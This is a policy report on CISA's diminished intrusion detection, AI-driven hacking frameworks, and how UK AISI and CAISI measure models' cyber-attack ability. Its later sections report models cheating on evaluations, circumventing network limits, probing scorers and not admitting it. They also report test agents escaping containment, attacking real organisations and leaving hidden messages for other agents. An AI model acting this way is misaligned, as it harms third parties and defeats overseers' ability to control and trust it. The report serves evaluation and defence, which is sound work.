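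The attackers controlled these machines from outside with Stowaway, a free tool that passes traffic through one compromised machine to reach others. On 15 July, the agency's endpoint software detected Stowaway on the first GeoServer machine and raised an alert, but nobody at the agency noticed it. The web server had no endpoint protection. On 24 July, the attackers used the same flaw to break into a second GeoServer machine. The agency had not yet patched that machine, but CISA's deadline for doing so had not passed.

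The agency's security staff noticed the intrusion on 31 July, when the endpoint software flagged a suspicious file on the database server. That was 20 days after the attackers got in and 16 days after the alert that everyone had missed. The agency contained the intrusion on 1 August and then asked CISA for help.

At first, CISA's team could not read all the logs because the breached agency had no procedure for giving outsiders access to its security tools. The team also had to wait for approval from the agency's internal board for technical changes before installing its own endpoint software. Once it had access, the team reconstructed much of the attack from web logs and traces that the attackers' scanning tool had left on disk, but it could not recover most of the files on one server.

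CISA credits the discovery to the breached agency's own endpoint software. EINSTEIN may well have recorded the attackers' connections to their outside server, but such a record is of little use until someone knows which address to search for. With a direct connection to the agency's endpoint data, a CISA analyst who was watching might have seen the alert on 15 July. The agency itself could have caught the attackers that day with its existing equipment if someone there had been reading the alerts.

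### What the cuts touched

The departures of 2025 and 2026 can't explain that failure, because CISA had lost little of its staff by the summer of 2024. But several of the teams that look for such failures, including the red teams, did lose people in those departures. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that six members of a highly technical threat-hunting and incident-response team resigned in a single day in early 2026, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. He expected the shutdown to make recruitment harder for a long time. The agency also had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, when Axios reported on the cuts in May 2026.

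The shutdown that began in February 2026 did further damage, much of it temporary. In written testimony for a March 2026 hearing, *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (2026), Andersen told the House Homeland Security Committee that only about 40% of staff could work. CISA kept its 24-hour operations centre open and continued to respond to imminent threats, but had to delay some incident response and security assessments. It also stopped work on the incident-reporting rule and cancelled all seven planned public meetings about it. Endpoint monitoring continued, but Andersen said it became harder to run because staff could do less about what they found.

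Andersen returned to Congress on 16 April and told House appropriators that CISA's resources for detecting and countering hacking threats were "more limited than I would like". By then, staff were back at work, but CISA could not pay for anything beyond salaries without a legal exception, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). The law also barred much of its usual outreach to partners. CISA cancelled plans to take on summer interns from a government scholarship programme for cyber specialists, which saved little money and lost the agency some of its most likely future recruits.

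Less is known about what states and local governments lost. In June 2026, Senator Warner asked CISA whether the departures had weakened its regional support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). Gottumukkala, speaking for CISA, emphasised what it still provides, pointing to free assessments, technical help, and $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants that DHS had offered to states and territories. A small city can use a grant to buy some endpoint software, but it still needs someone to monitor the alerts.

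The president's fiscal 2027 request would change the balance further. It proposes these changes to programmes that detect intrusions or test defences, according to Cybersecurity Dive:

| Programme | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| CyberSentry sensors on private networks | 75% cut |
| CADS, the data analysis system | 55% cut |
| Vulnerability assessments for infrastructure operators | $19.3 million cut, with perhaps 240 fewer penetration tests |
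| Threat hunting, vulnerability management and capacity building | $15.2 million cut |
| Regional operations | $42 million cut, including 71 field advisers |
| State cybersecurity coordinators | 53 more positions |
| Purchases for CDM | $66 million increase |

CISA expects to save about $29 million more through cheaper contracts for its joint work with industry, and says better technology would let it spend less on CyberSentry. Together, the changes would fund more tools for federal networks but reduce what CISA can see of private ones. The new state coordinators would offset part of the loss of field advisers, but 50 of the 53 would be junior. The cut to CADS is harder to reconcile with a focus on federal defence, because analysts use CADS to interpret the data from federal sensors.

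The administration argues that CISA can do more with better tools and fewer, more technical people. Gottumukkala told Congress that the agency needed a more capable workforce, "not a larger" one. Andersen had argued in October 2025 that agencies used too many overlapping security tools, and that consolidating them would free analysts from converting data into a common format, FedTech reported. The plan is reasonable for the early steps of detection. Software can collect logs and discard false alarms, and GAO's findings on CDM suggest that analysts lose a good deal of time to bad data. The plan is weaker for the later steps, when someone has to decide whether an alert is real, persuade the agency to act, and find out where else the intruder has been. Andersen's own testimony about endpoint monitoring during the shutdown supports this, since the software kept running but was less useful without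 the people.

### The alert of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools so that the model can carry out several stages of an attack with little human direction. CISA named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. It had already responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). MeriTalk reported that CISA gave no number and did not identify the federal agencies.

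According to CISA, the frameworks use familiar techniques and exploit the same kinds of flaws as before, but let attackers work faster, pursue more targets, and try more ways into each one. This mostly favours EINSTEIN's signatures and endpoint software, which can still recognise a familiar tool when a machine is operating it. The frameworks also tend to be noisy, and a burst of scanning from one address is easier to spot than a person trying one password a day. Help Net Security describes them as trading stealth for speed, and Ireland's cyber agency expects them to trigger decoy systems that defenders set up as traps.

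Defenders may have little time to detect an intrusion. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI wrote that some intruders using ARTEX had gained administrator-level access in less than three hours. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. MeriTalk reported research by Elastic, a security software company, that found attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In the 2024 case, the agency missed one alert but had another chance 16 days later. A faster attacker might take the data before the second alert.

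Detection alone doesn't stop an intrusion. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline may still take an hour. Roth also argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while an automated attacker can examine a small organisation's old web pages and forgotten servers. For CISA, that means serious intrusions at many more of the organisations least able to handle them.

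A team of fixed size copes badly with such growth, even if each case is no harder than before. Suppose a response team can close 20 cases a month. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and the team takes them in turn, a case takes on average 1/(c − a) months from arrival to completion, where c is the number of cases the team can close in a month and a is the number that arrive. That is about 3 days with 10 new cases a month, 6 days with 15, and a month with 19. Above 20, the backlog grows for as long as the attacks continue.

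The same formula applies when the team loses staff. If the team shrinks by a third, it can close only 13.3 cases a month, and with 10 new cases a month, each takes an average of 9 days instead of 3. With 15 new cases a month, which the full team could close in under a week each on average, the smaller team never catches up. These numbers are invented, and a real team would deal with the most dangerous cases first. But they show why a loss of staff that seems manageable in a quiet year can become serious when attackers automate.

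More hunters would shorten the queue, but they could not respond to every attack within minutes. Most of the advice in CISA's alert is therefore for the organisations themselves. CISA tells them to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch dangerous flaws, use phishing-resistant logins, and keep their logs on a separate platform that an intruder can't tamper with. It also asks them to decide in advance who may cut off a machine, and to rehearse their response. The agency in the 2024 case had not tested its response plan for a long time, and these measures would have helped it. They require little from CISA, but CISA can't make a water utility adopt them and has fewer people to help it do so.

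### Did fewer staff mean more missed intrusions?

A few days later, news of breaches at federal agencies intensified the argument about CISA's staffing. On 4 December, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX against several agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The affected systems reportedly included the FBI's National Crime Information Center and some at the Agriculture Department. China denies involvement, and investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information. Representative Bennie Thompson called the news "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA.

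The breaches don't show that the cuts were to blame. Earlier reports described an intrusion into an unclassified CIA system, but EINSTEIN does not cover the intelligence agencies. The Agriculture Department breach is a better test because CISA helps defend that department's networks. To judge CISA's part in it, one would need to know how long the intruders were inside, whether any sensor recorded them, and whether a lack of staff left an alert unread.

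Andersen's testimony at the March hearing is the most direct evidence for a link between CISA's resources and its ability to detect attacks. He said that "constrained incident response capacity" and delays in issuing directives created openings for adversaries. His testimony deserves some weight because acting directors don't often volunteer that their agency is falling short. But he was describing risks, during a shutdown he wanted Congress to end, and some of the limits came from the shutdown and ended with it. He did not identify an intrusion that CISA had missed because it had too few people.

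The 2025 GAO audit also doesn't establish whether staff turnover let attackers through. It examined whether CDM's tools worked, and GAO did most of the research before the largest departures. Twelve of the 23 agencies complained about turnover among outside staff, such as those at CISA and its contractors, and one said that training the newcomers had become a burden. These complaints show only that turnover makes the programme harder to run.

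The older cases also make it risky to blame the cuts for every failure. The agency's own staff missed the intrusion for five months in the red-team exercise and for 20 days in the GeoServer case, both before the departures, so a fully staffed CISA had not solved the problem. The cuts could still have made it worse, most likely for states and small utilities, which have few other places to get an assessment or help with an incident.

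Measuring the effect would mean comparing how long intruders stayed undetected before and after 2025, how often CISA found them first, and how long its teams took to arrive, while allowing for the growth in attacks. The most important intrusions for this comparison are those nobody has found yet. If the Brickstorm case is typical, some that began in 2026 will not be found until 2027 or later. Unannounced red-team exercises avoid this wait because the red team knows when it got in. CISA could repeat its 2023 exercise at several agencies and compare the results, but it would need to rebuild its red teams first.

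## How governments measure a model's hacking ability

A capability evaluation tests the AI model that might carry out an attack, unlike a red-team exercise, which tests the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI first obtain the model and build something for it to attack. They then give it tools and a computing budget, count its successes, compare the count with what people and other models can do, and report the result. Their choices during this process can change a score considerably.

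### Getting the model

Ordinary customers use a model through classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Developers treat UK AISI as a trusted testing partner and let it switch these filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In May 2026 CAISI announced plans to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Access before release can be brief; UK AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

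A model's score when tested without its filters overstates what the public could do with it today. A cyber agency still needs that score, because attackers can choose a model without working filters. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, expects open models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's current best model in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

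Open weights also make evaluation easier, since nobody has to grant access. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. They therefore had to rely on hosting arrangements that restricted which tests they could run, as they explain in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

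### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. UK AISI has a set of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

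Before April 2025, no model could complete a task in the expert tier. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, that model scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Watch reported. New runs or changed tasks might explain the different figure for Mythos Preview. Either way, a three-point gap between two models means very little when two measurements of the same model can differ by four points.

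An average score can also hide whether an attacker would benefit from retrying. A model that scores 73% might solve 73% of the puzzles every time and the rest never, or it might have a 73% chance of solving each puzzle. In the second case, five attempts would solve almost any puzzle.

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on a more detailed scale, ExploitBench. This set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each flaw: reaching the faulty code, crashing it, reading and writing memory at will, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But the overall score makes Kimi K3 seem closer to producing a working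 attack than it was, because it never reached the last stage, while the strongest models got there on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Mahmoud Ghanem, a researcher at UK AISI, said in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that hacking puzzles are unrealistic and too simple, and that they rarely include the monitoring a defender would have. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

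One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but UK AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching it.

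### Tools and a computing budget

A language model produces text, so the evaluator has to connect it to a computer that carries out its commands and returns the results. In its hardest test, UK AISI gave the models a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

Evaluators also limit how much text the model may process, measured in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens a run on the hard puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. Its performance was still improving near the 100 million limit, and the institute expects it would have got further with more tokens. Each score therefore applies to a particular token limit, and an attacker willing to use more tokens could succeed at some tasks that the model failed in testing.

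### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 30%, but the true rate could be very different. If the model has the same chance *p* of success on every run, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. A 95% interval leaves out values of *p* that would make the observed result very unlikely. With a *p* of about 7%, the model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and with a *p* of about 65%, it would get three or fewer just as rarely. The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%.

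Even a modest success rate can be enough for an attacker. At 30% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about half. These figures assume that the tries are independent. They might not be against one real company, where a failed attempt can alert the staff, but an attacker can also try ten companies once each.

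The table gives the published counts for two ranges, with 95% intervals calculated in the same way. Zero Energy is a newer and harder range.

| Range and model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones: newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
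| The Last Ones: Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each had a 45% chance per run would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence that it had improved. The average number of steps is useful too, because it includes the failed runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models in the same assessment.

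Kimi K3's single success shows that the model can complete the task, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network without human help. Its nine failures suggest only that an attacker would have to be persistent.

### A network with no planted way in

By July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the range could no longer distinguish the best models from good ones. It also contained a path its builders had planted for the model to find. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which has no such path. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

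Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for the office, administrators and researchers. The model starts with a network connection but no password, and has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. UK AISI gave the models this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

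GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault cut another run short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reported.

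An error in the network's router gave the models unintended help. It let them disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test models starting both inside and outside the network. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

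The intervals in the table reflect only chance variation between repeated runs on one network, so they don't account for any of the above. All 23 successes came on that network, with the same faulty router. Running the models a thousand more times there would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how the models would do on a network with a different design.

The Astra models can't yet be compared with Anthropic's, because the three models in UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are all from OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the UK AISI tests don't show it. The institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other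 developers' models later.

### Comparing with people and other models

UK AISI also converts its scores into human working time. It estimates how long each task takes an expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length, called the time horizon, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one.

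Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and UK AISI found that lifting the limit would make a reliable estimate impossible. If a model completes every task, the test can't measure how much longer the tasks could get before the model fails. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field and quotes a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

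CAISI puts models on a common scale even when they have taken different tests. Its method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*) / 400)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty succeeds 91% of the time. The scale is useful for following trends, but weaknesses in the tests carry over to the scores. Kimi K3's overall hacking score had a wider margin of error than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

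CAISI has used such comparisons mainly to judge how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall ability, and CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking at its release. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. Such a lag is probably the most useful number an evaluator can give a cyber agency, because it suggests roughly when anyone might be able to run models with today's restricted abilities on their own computers.

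### When a model cheats

A test overstates a model's hacking ability if the model looks up the answers, because an attacker breaking into a real company will not find the solution on a website. When CAISI reviewed records of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used an online solution three times and OpenAI's o3 had done so once.

UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity evaluations, with 475 runs each, and all five broke the rules of a task at least some of the time. They looked up answers, got around network restrictions, probed the scoring software and attacked unrelated systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models were not more likely to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models both acknowledged the cheating and called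 it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

An agent that gets around a test's restrictions can show real hacking ability, since a real attacker has no rules to follow. But escaping from a restricted network takes hacking ability and copying a flag from a website doesn't, and a simple count of successes treats them alike. Somebody has to read the records to tell them apart. UK AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs and people to review them, which is slow when a single run can fill 70 million tokens.

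### Keeping the test contained

A model told to break into a simulated network may attack a real one. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks, known as ranges, using seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters off.

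In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. UK AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found no evidence of resulting harm. The published figures imply that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

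The agents were trying to complete their task. UK AISI had given them internet access to download tools, but hadn't told them what they must not do with it. In several runs, a badly written prompt made the task seem impossible to complete without exceeding its scope, but other agents misbehaved even when their task was solvable. UK AISI also had no monitor watching the evaluation as it ran. It conceded that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

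Open internet access can also spoil the measurements. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The calculation for ten independent tries no longer works when later attempts can build on earlier ones.

UK AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how UK AISI tested whether the model would attack real targets. Another language model simulated the entire scenario, so no command reached a real system. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The method is safe, but it shows only what a model tries to do, not whether an attack would have worked, because the simulating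 model generates the results.

Several developers had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models under test had got out of their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and CAISI responded with joint guidance on containing tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It recommends technical limits on what a model under test can reach, and outside tools that check whether the model is using access it shouldn't have. It also advises testers to search for hidden messages that agents leave for each other, and to decide beforehand when to shut a test down. It recommends that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and encourages companies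 to let independent auditors examine their controls.

The most contentious advice is to avoid relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because a test produces more data than people can read. People can still check a sample and investigate alarms, and a firewall can block a connection without any review of the data. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies think containment is worth the extra cost.

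A cyber agency that ran its own evaluations would need the same precautions. UK AISI has some of the most experienced government evaluators, yet it discovered what its agents were doing only through a general security alarm.

### Who has the means to test

The Zero Energy results show that most of the cost of testing is labor. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost about $7,000 in model usage. The testing also took five months of work by people who know how to secure a company network and how to break into one.

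Britain can afford to hire many more such people than the United States has chosen to hire. UK AISI already had several times CAISI's $10 million a year when the British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about $160 million, or sixteen years of CAISI's budget, though the government will presumably spread it over several years.

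CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, after the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director.

CAISI has largely stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, last updated that month, seems to be among the last. CAISI may still be passing its results to other agencies, including CISA, but without public reports, power companies can't use the results and outside researchers can't check them.

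More recently, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Being part of the government doesn't by itself make an evaluator untrustworthy. UK AISI belongs to a ministry, and it published a frank account of its own failure in July. UK AISI also depends on foreign companies and on Washington, which temporarily blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that UK AISI was testing again by October. CAISI's silence is the more worrying sign, because without published results outsiders can't tell whether the White House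 has interfered.

The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the agency's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and is supposed to build partnerships with AI companies under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, which could include joint red-team exercises. OpenAI and others would rather have a civilian agency in charge of evaluating models. An intelligence agency can compare a model's methods with those of real foreign hackers, which CAISI would find difficult. But it tends to keep its findings classified, and many of the organisations that CISA advises have nobody cleared to read them.

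CISA doesn't appear to have published its own capability evaluation. It is helping to design a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and it runs a group that works with leading AI companies on cyber defence. Horizon notes concerns that CISA lacks the capacity for its new duties. Its depleted red teams have some of the right skills, but they also test federal agencies.

Britain's NCSC is a more realistic example for CISA to follow than UK AISI. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's design and left the testing to UK AISI. When the results came out, Haigh published advice on what they meant for British organisations. CISA could do the same with a few specialists, provided an American evaluator gave it detailed results quickly. It could also test open-weight models itself without asking a developer, but these models would be some months behind the frontier, and CISA would still have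 to contain them.

### Defenders who respond

None of the published ranges included a security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to attacks, which is a large gap. The Last Ones had no defenders at all, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy did have software that could protect individual machines automatically. Haigh warned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

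How much the lack of defenders in a test matters depends on the organisation being attacked. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice the attack and disconnect a machine, if the model's activity is conspicuous enough. The federal agency that attackers broke into through GeoServer in 2024 left its first alert unread for 16 days. For an organisation like that, a test without defenders may be fairly realistic. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

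Many real networks would be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which was small and new, with no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders look for. But the range had none of the cloud services that most companies now use to manage logins. UK AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human hacker, and it expects that a person steering the model, or a larger budget, could improve the results.

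UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. This will be harder than adding machines. Twelve 15-hour runs would require 180 hours of shifts for each analyst on duty, and the analysts would recognise the attack by the third run. An AI defender would be cheaper and could start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but the score would then depend on which defender the institute chose. CISA's own analysts would be a good choice for at least a few runs, because their response times are the ones that matter to the agencies they protect.

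## How CISA was left out of Mythos Preview and then got it

CISA can leave measuring AI models to other agencies, but it needs access to a model to search federal software for flaws with it. It heard about Mythos Preview before the public did, then waited about nine weeks to get it. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### Briefed in April, but without the model

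Before announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic told senior officials across the government what the model could do in attack and defence. An unnamed company official told Bloomberg that CISA and CAISI staff took part in these talks, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. The talks may have helped CISA decide what to warn banks and power companies about, but they didn't let CISA check any code.

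On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to try the model on their own systems. CISA, which is supposed to help banks defend themselves, still didn't have the model two weeks later, two anonymous sources told Axios. By then more than 40 other organisations had it, the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

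Other civilian agencies were waiting too. On 14 April Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed technology and security chiefs at several departments, including Homeland Security, under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". His office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), was preparing safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Three days later an OMB spokesperson said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). This did not contradict the email, which had promised only more information in the coming weeks.

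Barbaccia explained his caution on 28 April in CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). He had seen only laboratory evaluations, and "the jury is still out" on how the model would do against a network with alarms and human defenders. Some flaws also hardly matter in practice, such as one that an attacker could use only for four nanoseconds while a computer starts up. These are good reasons to doubt the model's strength as an attacker, but weaker reasons to keep it from defenders who want to examine their own code, because that work doesn't require getting past alarms or guards.

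He also said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, which seems to conflict with the reports about the NSA. He may have meant only civilian agencies, or may not have counted testing as deployment.

### Who had to agree

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, but the White House objected when it wanted to add about 70 organisations in late April. Officials thought Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would limit the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint". The government access that officials wanted to protect didn't extend to most civilian agencies.

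An agency also needed some sign of approval from the White House. In February President Trump had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OMB had issued a directive to the same effect. A court had since suspended the president's order, but a technology chief would have been taking a risk by relying on that alone. Barbaccia confirmed that ONCD, the White House cyber office, was coordinating the government's approach to Mythos.

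ONCD's control was probably informal, since the office has about 85 staff and little legal power of its own. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) quotes an earlier assessment that Congress gave the office's director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". The director's influence depends on being close to the president, and agencies tend to wait for permission from someone who might be that close.

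Finally, an agency had to satisfy its own security and purchasing rules. Normally, a cloud service must first pass FedRAMP, the government's security review for such services. An agency can then buy it, for example through OneGov, a discount scheme that the General Services Administration runs for the whole government. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026. Its service had already passed the review, so federal customers could use the new models a day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Staff at the health department had several of them by late July.

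Agencies that want to use a restricted model must also pass the developer's own vetting. OpenAI put government applicants for GPT-5.4-Cyber through the same checks as companies, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

The shutdown's spending limits were another obstacle for CISA in April. Anthropic's free usage credits might have paid for the model, but not for new servers or contractors.

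### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The February order grew out of a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Trump gave agencies six months to remove Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign firms suspected of helping spies.

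The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to fight the designations in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended one designation and Trump's order to all agencies. The General Services Administration then restored Anthropic's earlier status on 3 April, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But on 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

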